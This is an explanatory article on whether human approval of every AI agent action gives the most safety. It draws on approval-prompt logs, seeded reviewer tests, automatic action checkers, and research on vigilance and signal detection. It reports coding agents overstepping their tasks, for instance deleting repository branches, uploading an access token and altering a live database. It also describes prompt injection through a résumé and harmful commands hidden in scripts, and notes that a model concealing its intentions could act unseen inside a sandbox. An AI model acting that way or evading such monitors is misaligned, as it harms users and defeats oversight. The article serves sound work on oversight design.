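# Does human review of every AI action give the most safety?

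## What the claim about reviewing every action says

Human review of AI actions is a safety measure in which a person allows or refuses an action before an AI system takes it. It matters most for AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a command line, a browser or email. Unlike a chatbot's bad answer, which does no damage until somebody acts on it, an agent's bad command may delete files at once. Developers, companies and regulators therefore often want a "human in the loop", and in the strictest form a person approves every step. Many people think the strictest form is the safest and that anything looser trades safety for speed.

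### One session and its prompts

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, to fix a bug. The agent reads some files, finds the faulty function, edits it, and is ready to run the project's tests. If the developer has chosen Manual mode, the agent stops here and shows a prompt. An example in Anthropic's documentation has the title "Bash command", the description "Run the test suite", the command (`npm test`), and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The developer can approve the command, approve it and stop being asked about commands of this kind, approve it and switch to automatic checking, or refuse.

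This box is an approval prompt, a request that stops the agent until a person allows or refuses one action. An action is a single step in which an agent reads data or has an effect, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message.

A request to run the tests is easy to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and file systems, gives a harder case. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products likewise show only a raw command on a single line.

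The best source for the number of prompts is a set of real logs. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. The agents made about 2 million tool calls, each roughly one action, or about 111 per session. Manual mode would not ask for approval for all of these, since it allows file reads and a fixed list of read-only commands without a prompt. Judging by the types of call in the logs, about 40% were edits, builds, network commands and other general shell commands that would mostly need approval. Another 23% were file and version-control commands, some of which only read. As a rough estimate, a developer who never chose "don't ask again" would answer 45 to 70 prompts in an average session. Sessions vary a great deal, though. The median stretch of uninterrupted agent work lasted about 20 seconds,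 and one in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more.

### Terms and a running example

Total review is a rule under which a person must approve every action. Taken literally, the rule covers reads, and there is a reason to include them. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a file read can expose secrets without leaving any trace in the finished code. Anthropic describes Manual as the mode for reviewing every action, but most reads pass without a prompt, so even this setting falls a little short of the definition.

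Selective review means that a person reviews only some actions, chosen by risk, by uncertainty or at random. An automatic check is software, often another AI model, that allows, blocks or escalates each action without a person's input.

To compare these rules, imagine a company whose agents take 1,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, with one person to review them. "Harmful" here means that an informed person would have wanted the action stopped. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists cases from inside the company: an agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to change a live database. The figure of 10 in 1,000 is an assumption chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The nearest published figure, from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy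 in practice* (2026), is an estimate that 0.8% of actions by agents using its models were irreversible, but irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, are usually harmless.

Four measures describe how review works in this company. The last column shows a hypothetical case in which a person reviews every action, stopping 5 of the harmful ones and, by mistake, 20 of the harmless ones.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
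|---|---|---|
| Escalation rate | Share of all actions that go to a person | 1,000 of 1,000, or 100% |
| Prevalence | Share of harmful items among those the reviewer sees | 10 of 1,000, or 1% |
| Catch rate | Share of harmful actions put before a reviewer or check that it stops (the miss rate is the remainder) | 5 of 10, or 50% |
| False alarm rate | Share of harmless actions that a reviewer or check stops | 20 of 990, or about 2% |

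A catch rate is only as reliable as the agreement about which actions are harmful. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model label 125 agent actions in the role of three different reviewers. The cautious reviewer marked 45 as safe and the pragmatic one marked 87. Agreement among the three was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Human reviewers may agree more or less than these simulated ones did. But the 125 actions leaned towards hard cases, and in such cases two honest measurements of the same reviewer's catch rate could differ only because they relied on different judgments of which actions were harmful.

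### The claim and its hidden premise

The claim is that no rule that shows people fewer actions can stop more harm. Turan illustrates the intuition behind it with two imaginary guards for the same agent. One sends five actions a day to a person, and the other sends five hundred. Turan writes that most people pick the second when asked which is safer.

The claim is true for a reviewer whose chance of catching each harmful action they see doesn't depend on what else they see that day. The chance can differ between actions. For example, a deleted database may be easy to spot and a leaked password hard. The expected number of harmful actions stopped is the sum of these chances over the harmful actions shown. Showing one more action never lowers the sum, because it adds a chance of zero or more and leaves the others unchanged. The sum is therefore largest when the reviewer sees everything. Weighting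 each action by the damage it would do doesn't change the argument. A selective rule can only match full review, and only if the actions it leaves out are harmless or ones the reviewer would have missed anyway.

The proof depends entirely on its first assumption, that the chance of catching one action does not depend on how many others the reviewer has to judge. The claim relies on this assumption without stating it. The assumption is doubtful even if reviewers never tire. A reviewer with 1,000 actions to approve in an eight-hour day without breaks has just under 29 seconds for each, while one with 100 actions has nearly five minutes. If some harmful actions take two minutes to recognise, because the reviewer must open a script and read it, the first reviewer will have to let some of them through or leave other actions waiting. Fatigue and habit may lower accuracy further, and Turan's simulation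 of a tiring reviewer is based on that possibility.

### Two factors

Once accuracy can change, the harm that people stop depends on two quantities:

**share of harmful actions stopped by people = (share of harmful actions shown to a person) × (catch rate on those shown)**

The first factor, *s*, is the share of harmful actions shown to people, and the second, *c*, is the share of those that people catch. Under total review *s* is 1, so the share of harmful actions stopped is the catch rate under total review, *c*₁. A selective rule stops more harm whenever its *s* × *c* is greater than *c*₁. The claim therefore fails if *c* falls fast enough as *s* rises. Showing people 1% more of the harmful actions stops less harm overall if it lowers the catch rate by more than about 1%.

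The running example shows how much the outcome then depends on how actions are selected. Suppose a reviewer who sees all 1,000 actions stops 3 of the 10 harmful ones. Under each of three selective rules, the same reviewer sees 100 actions.

| Rule | Harmful actions shown | Prevalence | Catch rate needed to stop more than 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good risk ranking | 8 | 8% | above 37.5% |
| Poor risk ranking | 4 | 4% | above 75% |
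| Random choice | 1 on average | 1% | impossible |

All three rules escalate 10% of actions, so they save the reviewer the same amount of work. With the good ranking, the reviewer needs only a modest gain in accuracy to beat total review. With the poor ranking, the reviewer must become two and a half times as accurate. Random choice does worse than total review even with a perfect reviewer, who would stop 1 harmful action a day, compared with 3 for the overloaded reviewer. It is still useful for measuring what slips through. A simulation in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) also found that, under the fatigue its model assumes, fewer prompts help only if the remaining prompts are the ones that matter.

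The first factor, *s*, counts the actions that appear on the screen, whether or not a person examines them. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. Approving without examining, or rubber-stamping, leaves *s* unchanged and lowers *c*. A company that records only whether somebody clicked yes therefore can't tell how large *c* is.

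### Checked by something, or checked by a person

People arguing about review often conflate the claim that something checks every action with the claim that a person does. Here, machine coverage means the share of actions that an automatic check examines, and human coverage means the share that a person sees. Human coverage is the same as the escalation rate. A system can have complete machine coverage with almost no human coverage.

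*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), published by OpenAI, gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by the company's coding agent, Codex. Of these, 9,280 took place in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits which files the agent can change and whether it can reach the network. The other 720 had to cross the sandbox's boundary. With manual approval, Codex would have had to stop and wait for a person before each of the 720. Instead, a second AI agent reviewed them, approving 713 and denying 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and the other three reached the user.

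The share of actions reviewed by humans thus fell from 7.2% to 0.03%, but every boundary-crossing action was still checked before it ran. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation states that the sandbox and its limits stay the same and only the reviewer of the requests changes. Selective review in such a system therefore still limits the actions that aren't inspected.

Under either arrangement, no person or reviewing agent looked at the snapshot's 9,280 actions inside the sandbox. The sandbox limited the damage they could do, but nobody judged whether they were what the user wanted. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could act inside the sandbox in ways the reviewer never sees. Claude Code's automatic setting has a similar gap, since most reads and most edits within the working directory skip the checking model. The claim that every action is checked therefore needs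 verifying for each product, whether the reviewer is a person or a machine.

A company can put the same automatic check in front of total review, so machine coverage does not by itself refute the claim. But the check makes harmful actions rarer among those the person reviews. If it blocks 8 of the 10 harmful actions in the running example, the person must review the remaining 992 actions, of which 2 (0.2%) are harmful. In a fair comparison, both rules include the same check, and the question is where the person's attention then does the most good.

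### Why the claim appeals, and what would test it

Human review of every action is easy to state and audit, since each action either has an approval attached or does not. No one has to predict which actions are dangerous. It also records who made each decision. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the idea of the human in the loop partly to aviation, where a person must prevent unintended harm, and partly to autonomous weapons, where a person must authorise consequential acts. Laws such as the EU's AI Act have also adopted the idea. Mitchell and colleagues add that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight.

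Product defaults also lent the claim weight. In February 2026, Claude Code's default settings still required users to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, from 14 August, new sessions on most of its subscription plans start with an automatic check instead of approval prompts. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In its earlier engineering article, it conceded that switching to the automatic check was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action. The claim is strongest for reviewers who stay careful despite the number of prompts, but whether such reviewers are common has to be measured.

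A high approval rate doesn't show whether people review carefully. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and suggests that many click by reflex. That may well be true, but a perfect reviewer in the running example would approve 99%. Anthropic also reports that the same population of users rejects 39% of the plans Claude presents. This is stronger evidence of reflexive approval, though users may reject a plan over taste or method, which doesn't apply to single commands in the same way.

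A proper test would include known harmful actions among the AI's actions and count how many reviewers stop when they review every action and when they review only selected ones. The results would support the claim if reviewers' catch rates stay level as the number of prompts grows, or if selection misses so many harmful actions that fresher reviewers can't make up the loss. The evidence would count against the claim if reviewers who see fewer actions stop more of the harmful ones in total. That total has to include harmful actions that were never selected for review, so a higher catch rate on the selected actions is not enough.

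Some results don't clearly support either side. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Requiring approval for each action blocked more overreach by the agent than rules the participants had written in advance, which favours the claim. But most of the overreaching actions went ahead with a person's explicit approval. The most direct measurement so far of what people catch at an approval prompt is Anthropic's controlled study with 1,053 paid testers.

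## Measuring what reviewers catch

### Why an approval rate proves little

The easiest figure to collect about human review is the share of prompts that people approve. Anthropic put it at 93% for Claude Code early in 2026, and by August it had reached the 97% given earlier. A reviewer in the running example who approves 97% of the day's 1,000 actions refuses 30. Those 30 could include all 10 harmful actions, a catch rate of 100%, or none, a catch rate of zero. Since almost all actions are harmless, the approval rate mostly reflects how people treat harmless ones.

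The four-point rise is also hard to interpret. Users may have become less attentive, but agents may also have proposed fewer bad commands, and the people using them may have changed. The rate also leaves out actions that never produced a prompt. Anthropic reports that by June about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips approval altogether.

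Users reject only 3% of single actions, compared with 39% of plans. They may reject a plan because of its method, and a survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues supports this. When asked why they step in while an agent works, 65% said that it had misunderstood the task, 54% that it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. The 39% rejection rate is good evidence that people read plans, but it doesn't show how many dangerous commands they would stop if they read approval prompts as closely.

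Records of past incidents don't fill the gap either. Anthropic collected 52 real actions in which its agent had gone further than the user wanted, all from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The collection leaves out any harmful action that an employee approved and nobody ever noticed, so a human catch rate calculated from such records would be too high. The kind of test outlined in the previous section, known as a seeded test, avoids this problem because whoever plants the bad items knows how many there were to catch.

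### The study with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment, with none of their own code at risk. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen had changed, so approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous.

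The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit this result, runs from 11.6% to 15.8%. Sampling error is therefore a smaller concern than whether these testers resemble real reviewers. Auto mode, the Claude Code setting in which a second AI model judges commands, blocked the command in 937 of the same cases, or 89.0%.

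Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. The number of commands that both allowed and the number that both blocked can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

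If either could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Adding a person who reviews everything would have raised the catch rate by 0.6 percentage points.

The testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it let through. If their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. They refused 6, and a number that low would rarely occur by chance. The most likely explanation is that some dangerous commands look ordinary to both. A second reviewer helps most when it fails on different cases from the first, but these testers mostly failed on the same ones.

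The table also shows a risk in letting people overrule the check. If a person had to confirm each of auto mode's 937 blocks and decided as these testers did, only 137 blocks would remain. A reviewer who knew that the check had blocked the action would surely look harder, but the safety of this arrangement would depend on how much harder.

### Fresh reviewers also missed most of it

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate stayed flat, which suggests that the later commands were no harder to recognise.

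The decline may still overstate the effect of load. Each tester received one dangerous command, so the results compare different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned the position of the dangerous prompt at random.

The testers' high miss rate at the start deserves more attention than it has received in coverage of the study, which has focused on their later decline. Testers who had seen few prompts missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, only about 3 points less than the 86% missed by the whole group. The miss rate reached 95% after 50 prompts, but most of that failure was present from the beginning. Possible causes include habits from earlier work, absorption in the task, an unhelpful prompt and having nothing to lose. Showing reviewers fewer prompts would not by itself remove any of these.

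The decline is still large enough to matter for the claim about total review. By the formula in the previous section, a selective rule that raised a tired reviewer's catch rate from 5% to 17% would stop more harm than total review if it showed the reviewer over 29% of the harmful actions. If total review instead caught the group's average of 13.6%, the rule would have to show over 80%. In both cases reviewers would miss at least 83% of all harmful actions, and the company would need another way to stop those.

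All this is extrapolation, because no group of testers reviewed only selected actions. The study compares a machine with people who were asked about every action. It is strong evidence that those people were poor reviewers, but it doesn't show that they would have stopped more actions if they had seen fewer prompts.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. This matters because a tester who refused everything would have had a perfect catch rate. If the testers' refusal rate for harmless commands was about 3%, like the refusal rate among Claude Code's users, testers late in a session were hardly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a harmless one.

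### How far to trust the result

The most obvious objection is that Anthropic sells the product that did best in the test. It also chose the commands, and its announcement doesn't list them. A company may well test for the same kinds of danger that it built its check to recognise. But an outside vendor recorded the testers' answers, which makes the 13.6% harder to dismiss than the 89%.

Outsiders have focused on the second number. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), writing about the announcement on his blog, accepted that repeatedly asking people to approve actions fails. But he noted that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands, and he asked for more independent confirmation that it resists attacks. He gave the example of a third-party package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch model files before running the tests, using a command that looks harmless but steals data.

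*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) tested that kind of harm by hiding destructive code inside tools that an ordinary request would lead an agent to run. At least 35% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm with each of six existing safeguards, including auto mode. The study ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the judge, so the result doesn't carry over directly to Anthropic's own service. But it suggests that the 89% figure applies to commands whose danger is visible in the text. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) had already stress-tested auto mode in April, on requests that left unclear what the user had authorised. Neither of these independent tests measured people, and nobody appears to have repeated the study with human testers.

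Another objection is that the testers had little reason to be careful. They had no code of their own to lose, and if they believed the environment was disposable, approving a command that would wipe it might have been sensible. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. Developers with real code at stake also refuse very few prompts, although, as explained above, a low refusal rate proves little. The objection probably has some force, so the 13.6% figure is best read as a result for paid testers in a sandbox. A developer guarding a live database would probably do better, by an unknown amount.

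### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also studied sessions from real use in May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and the accounts had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database. Harm at severity 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level tested.

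These percentages are shares of flagged sessions only, so they can mislead. Suppose there are 1,000 manual sessions and 1,000 auto-mode sessions, and 6 of each involve serious harm, which the safety systems always flag. If the systems flag 95 manual sessions but 250 auto-mode ones, perhaps because blocked actions make a flag more likely, the percentages would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally safe. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to publish how often it flags each kind of session.

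Users also chose their mode. People who work on live systems may keep manual approval because a mistake would be serious, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. Auto mode lets the agent work for longer stretches, with more chances to go wrong, which biases the comparison in the other direction. The comparison is consistent with the controlled study but is much weaker evidence than an experiment that assigned the mode at random.

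### Other experiments with people

Another seeded study found similarly poor detection, even without a long run of prompts. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gave 303 people three realistic tasks each, such as choosing the best job candidate with the help of an AI agent. An attacker had manipulated the agent, for instance through a note hidden in a résumé. The researchers kept the study's purpose secret and asked afterwards whether anything had seemed unusual. Among people who had seen only a disclaimer at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure". A permanent reminder raised this to 20%, and an alert that interrupted the work raised it to 25%. People with technical expertise did slightly worse than the others in all three groups.

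Noticing something odd in an agent's answer is different from refusing a command, so the 8.6% and the 13.6% don't measure the same thing. But most participants missed the attack even though the whole session lasted about 40 minutes and involved few decisions, which fits the poor performance of Anthropic's fresh testers.

Reviewers did far better in an experiment where reviewing was their only task. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 agent requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays.

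| Display | Unsafe requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action added | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| User's instructions and a full log added | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, arranged around the consequence | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

Even with the barest prompt, the volunteers' catch rate was more than three times that of Anthropic's testers. The two groups differed in too many ways to attribute the gap to a single cause. The volunteers had no coding task to distract them, and every second request was unsafe. Hossain and colleagues warn that people who rarely see violations may behave differently. Only 20 people used each display, and the difference between the last two displays could be due to chance.

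The better displays take time to review, which adds up when a person reviews every action. At 33 seconds each, the 1,000 actions in the running example would take over nine hours a day, while 100 selected actions would take 55 minutes. A reviewer who checked all 1,000 and stopped 14% of the harmless ones would also interrupt the agents about 140 times. A company that reviews everything may therefore not have enough reviewer time to use the displays that help people judge best.

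The closest thing to a direct test of selective human review is the experiment with 113 people mentioned earlier, in which human review of every action beat rules written in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), which reports the experiment, also describes a third group, for whom an AI model allowed 8 of the 18 actions and sent the other 10 to the person for approval. Those 10 included all 7 in which the agent overstepped its task. People in this group and people who reviewed all 18 actions therefore saw every bad action, so the two groups could differ only in the share they caught.

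Reviewers didn't block a larger share of the overreach when they saw fewer prompts. People who saw all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of it, while people who saw 10 blocked 53.9%, even though they spent longer on each prompt (about 12 seconds against 8). With 34 and 44 participants in the two groups, chance could easily account for the difference in blocking rates, but the result doesn't support selective review.

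The test was also mild. Eighteen prompts in under two and a half minutes are unlikely to tire anyone, and 7 of the 18 were bad. Some of the overreach was barely harmful. In the group that approved every action individually, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do, but many of them may have wanted the call. Yan's result is evidence against the idea that a shorter list always makes people more accurate, but it is weak evidence about how well a reviewer would do on the 300th prompt of the day.

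### What developers say, and what goes wrong

The survey by Wu and colleagues gives little reason to think that careful people avoid this problem. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The figure for the remaining developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The habit was least common for reading passwords and other sensitive files, at 21%, and most common for connecting to the internet or outside services, at 36%.

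Developers who knew about the danger didn't inspect more closely either. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without a close look, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving without a close look more often than others did for six of the seven types of action. But people who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve four types of action, including destructive commands, without a close look.

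The survey relies on self-reports, and its participants, recruited from LinkedIn and a paid research panel, don't represent all developers. It measures inattention rather than how many harmful actions reviewers miss, since an action approved without a look is usually harmless. It is mainly useful for showing that a company can't pick its best action reviewers by looking at who reviews code well.

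The 290 public reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* show review failing in ways that faster clicking doesn't explain. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without prompts, so nobody reviewed them. In 31, the prompt hadn't made clear what the command would do, so even an attentive person could have approved it in good faith. A few reports involved both problems. Where the reports showed whether the user could recover, 40% of the losses were permanent.

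Such reports can't yield a catch rate, because people post when an agent destroys their files but seldom when they stop it from doing so. The 80 cases do show a drawback of reviewing every action, which is that users who find the prompts unbearable can turn them off. An experiment with compulsory prompts can't detect this, and a company that measures only the prompts its staff answer would also miss it.

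### How to run a seeded test

A company can measure its own reviewers much as Anthropic did. It first has to decide how many seeds it needs. If reviewers stop half of them, the uncertainty looks like this:

| Number of seeds | 95% confidence interval around a catch rate of 50% |
|---|---|
| 20 | 30% to 70% |
| 50 | 37% to 63% |
| 100 | 40% to 60% |
| 400 | 45% to 55% |

If review hardly works, twenty seeds are enough to show it, but showing that review works well takes more. Reviewers would have to stop 29 seeds out of 29 before the company could be 95% confident that they catch over 90%, and 59 out of 59 before it could be equally confident that they catch over 95%. Comparing two rules takes even more seeds. The company needs about 120 under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 15% to 30%.

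With two seeds a day, the reviewer in the running example would need ten working weeks to see 100, and the share of harmful items would rise only from 1% to about 1.2%. Ten seeds a day would cut this to two weeks, but would double the number of harmful items and might make the reviewer more alert than usual. One person's repeated answers are also weak evidence about other reviewers. Anthropic avoided both problems by giving each tester a single seed, which suits a large workforce better than a small team.

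Good seeds resemble the mistakes the company's agents make. Several could be based on Anthropic's incident log. An agent that hits a login error searches configuration files for other access tokens, which may be meant for a different task. Another, told to "cancel my job", picks the closest match by name and tries to delete it. A third repeats a failed deployment with the safety check switched off. Several people should first judge each seed independently, and the company should drop any they disagree on. Otherwise it will mistake some differences of opinion, like the approvals of the airport call, for failures of attention.

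Some seeds should contain a danger that the command doesn't show. *Shall We Approve?* gives an example. The command `make clean && make` normally deletes old build files and rebuilds the program, but a separate file in the project determines what it deletes, which could be the build folder or the source code and its history. A reviewer who sees only the command can't tell which. The company should score such seeds separately, because a miss there is a fault in the prompt that retraining the reviewer won't fix.

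Wu, Chen and colleagues also paired every dangerous task with a safe twin that had the same request and command but a harmless tool. This design is worth copying because it lets researchers measure the false alarm rate on safe tasks that look as suspicious as the dangerous ones, and identify reviewers who catch dangerous tasks merely by refusing anything unfamiliar.

The company should place seeds at random, some early in a shift and some late, and record how many prompts came before each one. It can then separate the effect of load from differences between reviewers, which Anthropic's published figures don't allow. Reviewers can know that they are being tested, as long as they don't know when. They should learn afterwards what they missed, but in a short study it is better to wait until the end, because revealing one seed makes them watch for the next.

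Approving a seed must do no damage. The simplest method is Anthropic's, which changes only the text the reviewer sees and keeps the underlying command harmless. If the reviewer refuses, the system should then show the real command for a separate decision. Otherwise, the agent will treat a harmless step as forbidden. Seeds that depend on a file or a script need more protection, so the company can run them in a disposable copy of the project with no network access. It should also mark each seed in its logs so that the security team doesn't investigate it as a real incident.

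Finally, the company has to decide where to insert the seeds. Seeds given directly to the reviewer measure how well the reviewer catches them. To compare total review with selective review, the company should insert the seeds earlier, before any automatic check or selection rule. A seed then counts as a miss if nothing stops it, whether a person approved it or never saw it.

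## Why reviewers miss rare harmful items

A seeded test shows how many harmful actions a reviewer misses but not why, and the remedy depends on the cause. A break helps a tired reviewer, but not a fresh one who has learnt, correctly, that almost every action is harmless. Studies of radar operators, airport screeners, radiologists and computer users point to four main causes. Attention declines over a long spell of work. People are more likely to miss an item when items of its kind are rare. They stop noticing a warning they have seen many times, and they come to rely on a system that is usually right.

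### Decline over time on task

The classic experiment on declining attention is the clock test, which the psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1948 after studying the problems of wartime radar operators. Volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in one-second steps for two hours, and reported the rare occasions when it jumped two steps at once. They missed about one jump in six during the first half-hour and about one in four after that. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues confirmed that people get worse at telling signals from non-signals during this kind of task, and that how much worse depends on the type of task and how fast events arrive.

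Some of the decline may come from reviewers learning how rare harmful items are, rather than from tiredness. In 1967 Colquhoun and Baddeley showed that people's detection fell more steeply if their practice session had contained many signals. These people started the real watch expecting too many signals, and reported fewer as they learnt the true rate. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's agent sessions could partly reflect the same learning.

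Approving actions also differs from watching a dial. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, points out that the signals in these "vigilance" experiments are fleeting, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. An approval prompt also stays on the screen, so a reviewer who loses focus for ten seconds can still read the command afterwards. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, cite evidence that the laboratory decline may not occur when professionals read mammograms, perhaps because the work matters to them.

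Being able to sustain attention seems to help a little in searches for rare things. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Peltier and Becker (2017) gave 141 students a 15-minute attention test and measured how well each student's performance held up over the test. This score had a correlation of 0.29 with accuracy in a separate search for rare targets, so it accounted for only about 8% of the differences in accuracy between students.

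### Repeated warnings and trusted systems

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they encounter repeatedly. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at computer security warnings on five consecutive days. The brain's response to a warning weakened with repetition and recovered only partly overnight. In a three-week field experiment with warnings about phone apps, people also heeded the warnings less over time, though the decline was smaller when the warnings kept changing their appearance.

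However, people don't ignore all familiar warnings. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013) covers more than 25 million warnings in two web browsers. Chrome users clicked past 70% of warnings about a site's security certificate, which are usually false alarms, but users of both browsers clicked past a quarter or fewer of the warnings about malware and phishing. Reviewers may find it harder to pick out the serious approval prompts, because most prompts look the same whether the command runs a test or deletes a database.

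Reliance on automation is a different problem because it concerns what the reviewer believes about a particular item. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers did several flight-simulator tasks at once while an automatic system watched the engines. They noticed far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. When watching the engines was their only task, they detected failures well. A developer who approves actions while writing code is at greater risk of missing failures than a reviewer whose only task is to work through a queue.

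Reviewers' reliance on an agent is easy to confuse with the effect of rarity. If only 1% of the agent's actions are harmful, "I trust the agent" and "harmful actions are rare" describe the same experience. Reliance becomes a separate cause when reviewers also see a verdict on each action, such as an automatic check's label that a command is safe.

### Rarity on its own

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures made of overlapping, see-through shapes, like those in an X-ray. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to Kunar and colleagues. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

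The effect also appears among professionals at work. Wolfe describes a study in which radiologists read 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, in a special session. With the radiologists' consent, the researchers also slipped the same 100 cases into a hospital's normal workload over many months. In ordinary screening, only three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a news report on the study, readers missed 12% of the cancers in the special session and 30% of the same cancers in the clinic. There were somewhat fewer false alarms in the clinic. Wolfe suggests that rarity might account for perhaps half of the cancers that screening misses. But a clinic differs from a special session in more than how rare cancer is, so this is an upper estimate.

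How likely people are to spot a target depends on how often that kind of target appears, as well as how often targets appear overall. Mitroff and Biggs analysed data from a game in which players look for illegal items in luggage in *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014). Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A reviewer who often sees agents delete the wrong file may therefore still miss the first agent that emails out a password.

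Rarity seems to change how much evidence a person needs before calling something a target, and when they stop looking. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019), a review of X-ray screening research, reports that people looked at fewer objects in each image when targets were rare. For someone approving agent actions, stopping early means judging a command by its name without opening the script it runs.

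### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory explains how a reviewer can miss more harmful actions without becoming less skilled. Suppose the reviewer's impression of how suspicious each action looks can be written as a number. For harmless actions, these numbers follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For harmful actions, they follow the same curve with a higher average. The difference between the two averages, called *d′* ("d-prime"), is the reviewer's sensitivity. When *d′* is larger, the curves overlap less, so fewer mistakes are unavoidable.

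The reviewer stops every action whose suspicion exceeds some threshold *k*, the decision criterion. With Φ standing for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value, the two rates are:

**catch rate = Φ(*d′* − *k*)**

**false alarm rate = Φ(−*k*)**

Raising *k* lowers both. The best threshold is the point where stopping an action and allowing it have the same expected cost. If *p* is the prevalence of harmful actions, that point is:

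***k* = *d′*/2 + (1/*d′*) × ln[((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss)]**

As harmful actions become rarer, (1 − *p*)/*p* grows and the best threshold rises. The table applies the formula to a reviewer whose sensitivity is always 2.

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best *k* | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Harmless actions stopped per 1,000 reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
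| 50% | 1 | 1.00 | 84% | 16% | 79 |
| 20% | 1 | 1.69 | 62% | 4.5% | 36 |
| 1% | 1 | 3.30 | 10% | 0.05% | 0.5 |
| 1% | 10 | 2.15 | 44% | 1.6% | 16 |
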